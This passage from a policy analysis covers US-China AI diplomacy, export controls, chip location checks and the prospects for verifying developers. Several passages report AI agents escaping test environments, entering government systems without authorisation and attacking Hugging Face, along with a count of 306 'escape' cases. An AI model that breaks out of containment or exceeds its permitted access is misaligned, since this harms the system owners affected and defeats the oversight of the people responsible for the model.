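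These remarks suggest that Beijing would examine any safety proposal for its effect on the balance of power. Export controls give it a reason to do so, especially when the same people in Washington support both the controls and the proposal. The remarks do not prove that the controls caused the suspicion, since Chinese officials distrusted American intentions long before 2022.

Chinese developers, who have an interest in getting more chips, also told Graylin and colleagues in July that the controls make their models less safe, because laboratories short of chips are more likely to test less thoroughly. Asking a model a few thousand questions takes very little computing compared with training it, so a chip shortage cannot explain why China's national standard omits tests for biological weapons. A shortage might explain why a company skips long trials of models that act on their own, because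 those trials need much more computing.

The strongest reason to think controls hinder verification is their effect on Chinese chip production. McGuire says in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that there are now two separate industries, with Chinese AI chips both designed and made in China. Chinese engineers told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the international leaders, and that companies still train their best models mainly on Blackwell-class hardware abroad. Huawei makes up for some of the difference by linking as many as 8,192 chips in one system. According to congressional projections, China will make chips as good as the H200 in 2028.

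An outsider can estimate China's stock of American chips from the manufacturer's sales, though smuggling makes the estimate less accurate. Nobody outside China has the sales records for Huawei's chips. By Rhodium's figures, if the American stock in 2030 is 100 units, China would have 33 under the looser policy if its own factories succeed and 20 if they don't. Under the tighter policy, it would have 20 or 6. Success would therefore add less than half of China's total under the looser policy, but about 70% under the tighter one. In that last case, China would depend mostly on the chips American inspectors know least about.

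The Match Act might reduce this uncertainty by keeping Chinese production small. But Techkoll reports that the bill would also press allied countries to stop servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories. The foreign engineers who service this equipment see how many machines a factory has and how hard it runs them. If they leave, governments lose a useful source of information for estimating Chinese production.

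Renting has the opposite effect. When a Chinese company trains a model in an American company's data centre, the American company has a record of how many chips were used and for how long, and can cut off access. Rhodium's looser policy would therefore give Washington a rough form of compute accounting without a treaty. Chinese companies would hesitate to keep their most valuable weights on a rival country's machines, and the army presumably would refuse to. Still, Washington could use licences under the November rule to get this accounting, by allowing large rentals only if the data centre reports them.

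### Whether Beijing still links chips to talks

Beijing may no longer make looser chip controls a condition for AI talks, as the government adviser told ChinaTechNews, but Chinese requests for looser controls have continued. In Shanghai that July, Graylin heard more complaints about export controls and blacklists than about tariffs. Chinese contacts most often asked Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips, which they thought would be easier to get than the most advanced chip-making machines.

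They presented removing companies from the lists as an easy way for Washington to show good faith. They did not ask for Huawei's removal, because the company regards its listing as permanent. This request is narrower than an end to controls, which suggests that Beijing no longer expects controls to end.

BIS announced the remote access rule days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. The meeting went ahead, and Trump came back speaking of "joint guardrails". So a major new control does not necessarily stop the two leaders from discussing AI. But Beijing concedes much less by meeting than by admitting inspectors, and it might have offered more in Shenzhen without the rule.

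### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, making it slow enough to meet America's 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it anyway, which stopped sales. In mid-July Nvidia announced that Washington had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China would get only America's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

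Meanwhile, US policymakers were discussing how to track chips. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, which would require exporters to verify where their advanced chips were. On 23 July, the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location checks to keep chips out of countries such as China.

Eight days later China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia. The regulator said American experts had revealed that the company's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of "back doors" in the H20 and hand over supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a blog post the following week, its chief security officer also argued against adding any, because hackers and hostile states could exploit a hidden switch.

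The CAC published no technical evidence. But Yuyuan Tantian, the account tied to state television, called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, especially for government work. Washington had by then agreed to license the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it in August, and later said it had never received large orders.

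Beijing had several possible motives. A security official could reasonably fear a chip that reports its position to a foreign company, particularly after August, when Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers. But the CAC acted when sales resumed, more than two months after Cotton introduced his bill, and the dispute helped Huawei by keeping a competitor out. Lutnick's remark had also offended Chinese leaders, according to the Financial Times.

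China's later conduct fits the industrial motive at least as well as the security one. Beijing has both approved and restricted H200 imports, as Lawfare notes, while Chinese companies have kept training models on American chips abroad. If back doors had been its only worry, Beijing would have had reason to object to those chips too, since they hold some of the country's most valuable models. But it may have worried less about them because they were outside Chinese government systems.

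### Location checks since then

A location check can be quite simple. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip must be within a distance of

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in China. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the key to another device.

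Nvidia built software of this kind in 2025, first for its Blackwell chips, and let customers choose whether to install it. The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal requirement. The check does not reveal what a chip is computing or require a way to switch the chip off.

Such checks would also help outsiders count the chips in China. If Nvidia has sold N chips and the checks show that V of them are elsewhere, at most N − V can be in China. If it has sold ten million and 97% have passed the check, 300,000 would still be unaccounted for, about ten times as many as a secret training run would need to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. To rule out such a run, the checks would have to cover about 99.7% of the chips, including broken ones, older ones without the software, and those whose owners had not installed it. The method also doesn't cover Huawei's chips.

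Belfield describes a more ambitious check: an auditor sends puzzles to chips at random, and a chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be running undeclared training. The auditor learns only whether the chip was in use, which should make the method acceptable to a government worried about secrets. After the H20 dispute, Beijing would probably reject the method if an American company built it into the chip under an American law. The CAC objected to the possibility of a tracking feature before any law required one.

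Both countries are therefore more likely to accept verification equipment that sits outside the chip and that their engineers can take apart, like Cankaya's network taps. Washington would likewise distrust a Chinese monitor built into a Huawei chip. If Congress wants built-in checks to be part of an agreement one day, it could limit the Chip Security Act to checking location and publish the mechanism's design, so that Chinese engineers could confirm that the mechanism does nothing else.

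### Chips in return for conditions in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted American conditions in return for chips. The United States extended its export controls to parts of the Middle East in 2023, partly because it feared that chips or their computing power would reach China. The Biden administration nevertheless approved a deal between Microsoft and G42, the Emirates' leading AI company (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

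Under that deal, announced in April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. G42 had already agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. It also accepted security rules under an assurance agreement developed with both governments. Divyansh Kaushik, a security consultant interviewed for TBPN Digest (2025), saw this as the template for later agreements.

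Trump reached much larger deals on a visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The Emirates planned a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, promised to match the chip buyers' spending at home with equal investment in the United States, and agreed to bring its security rules closer to America's. In June it was still unclear whether the security conditions bound companies or governments, and whether Huawei equipment could be used in the same data centres. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed a separate security framework for the sales, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025).

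The chips were slow to arrive. The Commerce Department licensed Microsoft's shipments to the Emirates in September 2025. In November it allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. American law keeps the details of export licences confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often anyone inspects the sites or what they find.

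| Buyer | What it accepted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Removal of Huawei equipment by G42, security and reporting rules, investment in the United States | Licences for Microsoft, then for G42 |
| Saudi Arabia | Security and reporting rules, investment in the United States | Licences for Humain |
| Malaysia | Its own permit system for re-exporting American AI chips, from July 2025 | A new American licence requirement in November 2026 |
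| China, for the H200 | Tests in the United States and checks on buyers and remote users | Licences case by case, which Beijing has partly declined to use |

The Gulf states show that governments with little outside scrutiny will accept intrusive conditions when they badly want chips and cannot make their own. In the calculation above, v was high, and s was low because American companies were to run much of the equipment and neither country had a frontier model to hide from them. The United States was also their main military partner.

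None of this is true of China. The conditions also had a different purpose, to keep chips and computing away from Chinese users, and they did not require anyone to test whether a model was dangerous. Belfield's plan to sell chips only to states with certified AI rules would add that requirement. Washington could try the plan first in the Gulf, where it already has leverage and reporting duties are already in place.

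Malaysia's experience is more discouraging. It introduced permits for re-exporting American chips, partly in response to American complaints about smuggling. Sixteen months later, BIS cited the same risk when it imposed a licence requirement. That requirement may have been justified if the permits had not stopped the smuggling, but a Chinese official could still conclude that cooperation does not protect a country from further restrictions. Techkoll reports that Malaysia is now building two separate national AI systems with American and Chinese technology.

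### What evidence would settle the question

A small trade would be more informative than another round of general controls. Graylin suggests a trial removal of a few non-sensitive companies from the American lists, which Washington could reverse. If Washington asked in return for something outsiders can't see now, such as a foreign observer at a Chinese company's pre-release tests, Beijing's answer would show whether it is willing to exchange access for relief. Sceptics of such trades reply that Washington would be handing over real capability in return for goodwill. That objection would be much weaker if China had to admit the observer before any company came off the lists.

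Chinese purchases will also help show how much bargaining power American chips provide. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, enough for nearly 70 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. If Beijing lets these companies buy freely, American chips are still valuable enough to bargain with. If it keeps limiting imports while its developers are short of computing power, it values independence more than access to the chips, and a threat to withhold them would be unlikely to win many concessions.

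The remote access rule will provide another test when its 90-day period ends in February 2027. Supporters of throttling should expect Chinese companies to seek licences and Beijing to become more willing to discuss terms, while critics should expect Beijing to order more Huawei chips, restrict exports of its own models and demand more in return for talks. Beijing might do some of each, and the Shenzhen meeting and the defence bill will make it hard to attribute any change to the rule alone. An explicit Chinese offer of access in return for licences would be much clearer evidence than a change in tone.

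## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and whether Washington would accept checks itself

In official talks, neither China nor the United States has publicly offered to let foreign inspectors examine its AI developers. The two governments have mostly agreed to keep talking and to warn each other if something goes badly wrong.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call it a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* also criticises the American team, because it came from the White House and the State Department rather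 than from agencies that know how to test frontier models. The channel ended with the change of US president in January 2025.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander do not count this as a formal agreement, because neither leader made his own restraint depend on the other's. Their officials negotiated when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. This also explains why nobody asked for inspectors, since a government that does not want a machine to launch its missiles gains nothing by secretly breaking such a promise.

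Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington still had not issued a matching statement when the Asia Society wrote its analysis that summer.

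On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of trade talks, in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results as the visit ended. The table compares the two governments' wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and adds what each has said about testing.

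| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Tests before release | On the expected agenda, Bessent said in November | Not listed |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same technology. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term. Beijing kept writing "AI". The difference does little harm in an announcement, but in an agreement about which models a company must test, different definitions would give each government a way to avoid its commitments.

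The Chinese foreign ministry also announced plans for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is much broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent described its scope in two ways in the same interview, as "any military decisions" that AI makes and as any "major military operation". Under the first version, a person might have to approve every shot from an automatic anti-missile gun, whereas the second would only require a person to approve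 the operation.

It is not publicly clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue, so officials may have treated the leaders' meeting as the November round. AsiaOne's account of his remarks after the summit mentions no separate session.

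| Meeting | Result on AI | Can either side verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | There was no commitment to verify |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over nuclear use | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A promise to hold a dialogue | Yes, by turning up |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Only that the meetings and the line exist |
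| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | No |

Neither government can verify any promise the other has made about how it builds or uses AI. The Shenzhen understanding would be especially hard to check. An officer who takes two seconds to approve a machine's choice of target still counts as "involved". A foreign observer can see the strike but not how the decision was made, and checking that would require records from military command systems, which both governments would be very reluctant to share.

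### What would count as an incident

Bessent described the channel on 10 November as a direct way for the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents qualify or what a government should do after a warning. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, adds that the two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. Beijing does not want Washington alone to define such a threat.

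The channel's usefulness will depend largely on its threshold for reporting incidents. Huxiu cites a British count of 306 cases in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped control. Reporting all of them would mean about ten warnings a day, and officials would soon stop reading them. Washington's original proposal covered only incidents that could threaten national security, which might exclude nearly all cases.

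Two recent American cases fall in between. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. In July about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. If a model had entered a Chinese ministry's server instead, Beijing could have mistaken it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call might have prevented retaliation. That is a good reason to include any case in which a model enters another country's systems, even if it does no damage.

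According to Huxiu, CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because an AI chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear parts bound for Iran. A senior analyst stopped the operation at the last moment. Huxiu suggests that this near miss prompted the channel, but neither government has linked the two, and the timing alone is weak evidence. The case does show a weakness in relying on voluntary warnings, because the American officials who discovered the error would have had to tell Beijing how close they had come to boarding its ship.

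Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks the channel can work without strategic trust because it relies only on shared vulnerability (quoted in Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He wants named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. But the channel would be of little use if the official receiving a call needed permission to answer it, and past experience is less encouraging. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

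Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out that the plan also leaves out companies. A developer will usually know about an incident long before its government does. A 2025 California law gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. A government that learned of an incident after two weeks could hardly warn anyone else promptly. Each country would therefore need faster reporting at home, which it could arrange without letting in foreign inspectors.

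### Why the talks move slowly

He Lifeng and Bessent lead the AI talks because they already led the trade talks. Neither runs the agencies that would have to carry out an agreement. He Lifeng oversees finance, commerce and trade negotiations, but the internet regulator that approves Chinese chatbots answers to a party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, is a leading figure. The industry ministry, the planning commission, the police, the intelligence service and the army also have their own interests. According to the Asia Society, the foreign ministry can discuss principles but lacks the rank and the technical staff to direct any of these bodies.

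Washington has much the same problem. The Treasury does not normally play a major role in AI, and Bessent's small staff has to coordinate agencies that each want to take part. CAISI, the government's testing body, knows the most about evaluating models but has no power over their release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while the government set up a new testing framework, although CAISI published results on Kimi K3 soon afterwards.

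Even the experts lack obvious counterparts. CAISI is a single agency, whereas China's CnAISDA is a network of institutions that does no testing itself, though several of its members do. An American tester who wanted to compare methods would have to find out which member had both the skill and the authority to reply. Such divisions of authority also help explain the scripted exchanges that American officials complain of, since a Chinese diplomat who cannot commit the security services has good reason to keep to the prepared text.

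Some American arguments for the talks may also make Beijing more careful. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said in July that dialogue helps Washington understand China's vulnerabilities, and spoke of being able "to exploit" them (quoted by Chow). A Chinese expert who spoke frankly about a failed safety test would be revealing such a vulnerability.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid many of these difficulties by not negotiating. They want officials from both countries to compare methods for reducing a few agreed risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Each government would then act on what it learned without waiting for the other. Chip controls, open models and Chinese access to American systems would stay off the agenda. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, also wants to keep chip controls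 out of the talks, but he would use them to seek actual limits on China's development and modest ones on America's.

The less ambitious plan needs no verification, so it could begin at once. But it can only produce steps each government would have taken anyway, as at Lima. A government may be unwilling to make its companies delay profitable models if foreign rivals don't have to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and limits on release may come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

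### The copying accusations

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The agencies included the National Security Agency, and the firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Lim and Kok report that Beijing called the charge "groundless".

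The method at issue is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers to a very large number of questions. This can transfer some of the strong model's abilities without stealing its weights, and it usually breaks the American company's terms of service.

The accusations did not stop the talks, but they make audits harder to arrange. A tester who queries a model also collects its answers, so an American developer could refuse Chinese testers by arguing that they might use those answers for training. The developer could limit the number of questions and hide the model's raw reasoning, which is especially useful for copying the model. But evaluators want to read that reasoning because it can show that the model is deceiving them.

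An audit could also help settle the dispute. Chinese assessors already read samples of a company's training data before a chatbot's release, and a trusted outsider could search the same data for answers generated by American models. Finding none in a sample would not prove the company innocent, since it could have removed them beforehand. Still, a company confident of its record could benefit from such a search, and if the search found nothing, American agencies would have to produce better evidence or drop the charge. Neither government has proposed such an audit. George Chen of The Asia Group expects the two governments to take up distillation at later meetings.

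### Would the United States open its own developers?

Trump has fairly consistently resisted AI regulation. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

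Trump has nevertheless claimed credit for "joint guardrails" with Xi. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are promises each government applies to itself, but they are hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate.

Washington has begun to examine models itself, but mostly in secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Security agencies, working with CAISI, use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

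A sensible reason to classify such a test is that a published threshold would show hostile states what American agencies consider a serious weapon. But secrecy also makes it much harder to carry out the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. If American officials cannot describe their main test, they will have little to show Chinese colleagues beyond what CAISI has already published.

The Asia Society suggests that it may be easiest to start with nuclear, biological and radiological risks, because neither country wants terrorists to acquire such weapons. The American expertise on these risks is at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The two governments could share general procedures, such as how many experts to consult or how to remove a model's safeguards before a test, without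 sharing the test questions. Kyle Chan of Brookings likewise thinks cooperation could begin with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

American export controls may also restrict foreign testers' access to models. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company withdrew Fable from the market. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in mid-July it was still limiting Mythos to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. They also report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the original Mythos. Beijing's draft controls on exporting its best models would similarly restrict American testers. An agreement on testing would therefore need exemptions from both countries' export laws.

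American companies would also object. Anthropic and OpenAI kept some secrets even from evaluators they had chosen, and they would presumably keep more from inspectors Beijing helped choose.

Yet the United States does let international inspectors into private companies when it wants a treaty enough. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and opened its chemical plants to routine visits, but Congress attached conditions. The law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate required that no chemical samples leave the country for analysis. If a company refuses entry, the government needs a warrant.

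Congress would probably want similar terms for AI, and China would then claim them too. A ban on taking samples abroad would do little harm, because inspectors could test a model inside the developer's country. The president's power to refuse an inspection would do more harm, because either country's leader could use it to exclude the most advanced model, the one inspectors would most want to see.

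### How American firms and officials treat Brussels

The European Union already has the kind of authority over American developers that an international body would need. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

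Most leading American developers have chosen to sign the Commission's code of practice. They had a large market to protect, and the code's vague standard of "appropriate" access for outside evaluators gave them some discretion over how much access to provide.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both how they contain and test their models. Formal investigations would be a harder test of how much the two companies will show, but they had not begun by 4 December, so the outcome is unknown.

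The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. China's rules have a similar gap, since a developer files nothing about a model that it uses only internally. If the lawyers are right, neither regulator can demand information about the stage of development at which these accidents happened. An international agreement that copied either law would have the same gap.

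American officials have been much more hostile to foreign regulation than American companies have. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments imposing stricter rules on its technology firms. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. He was addressing allies, and American companies have far less reason to fear inspectors from allied countries than inspectors from China.

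Washington could consistently resent EU regulation of American companies and still accept mutual checks with China. The EU gives Washington no right to examine European companies, and Europe has few frontier developers that Washington would want to examine. An agreement with China would let American inspectors, or others they trusted, examine the foreign industry that most worries the US government. But no American official has publicly said that Washington would accept such a deal.

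### Developers who ask for verification

The best reason to think Washington might accept checks is that leading figures at the main American developers asked their government for verification tools in July 2026. Amodei wants an agreement with China on the speed of development, and any tool for checking it would have to work in both American and Chinese data centres.

American drug companies opposed biological weapons inspections in 2001, but an administration that wanted an AI deal with China could now expect help from some of the companies the deal would bind. Those companies have a commercial reason to help, since a developer that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors.

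But asking for tools commits a company to very little. None of the main American developers has publicly invited a Chinese inspector, and Amodei wants tighter chip controls as well as a deal. Companies also cannot sign treaties. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can drop it, as happened with the Geneva talks.

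Government policy therefore matters more than the developers' requests, and in December 2026 it is largely at odds with them. Trump dismissed Amodei's proposed slowdown within days, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington could change course by funding the verification research the companies requested or by publishing an unclassified version of its own tests, neither of which would require admitting foreign inspectors. Either step would give Chinese officials something to examine when they ask whether the United States would accept the checks it wants for others.
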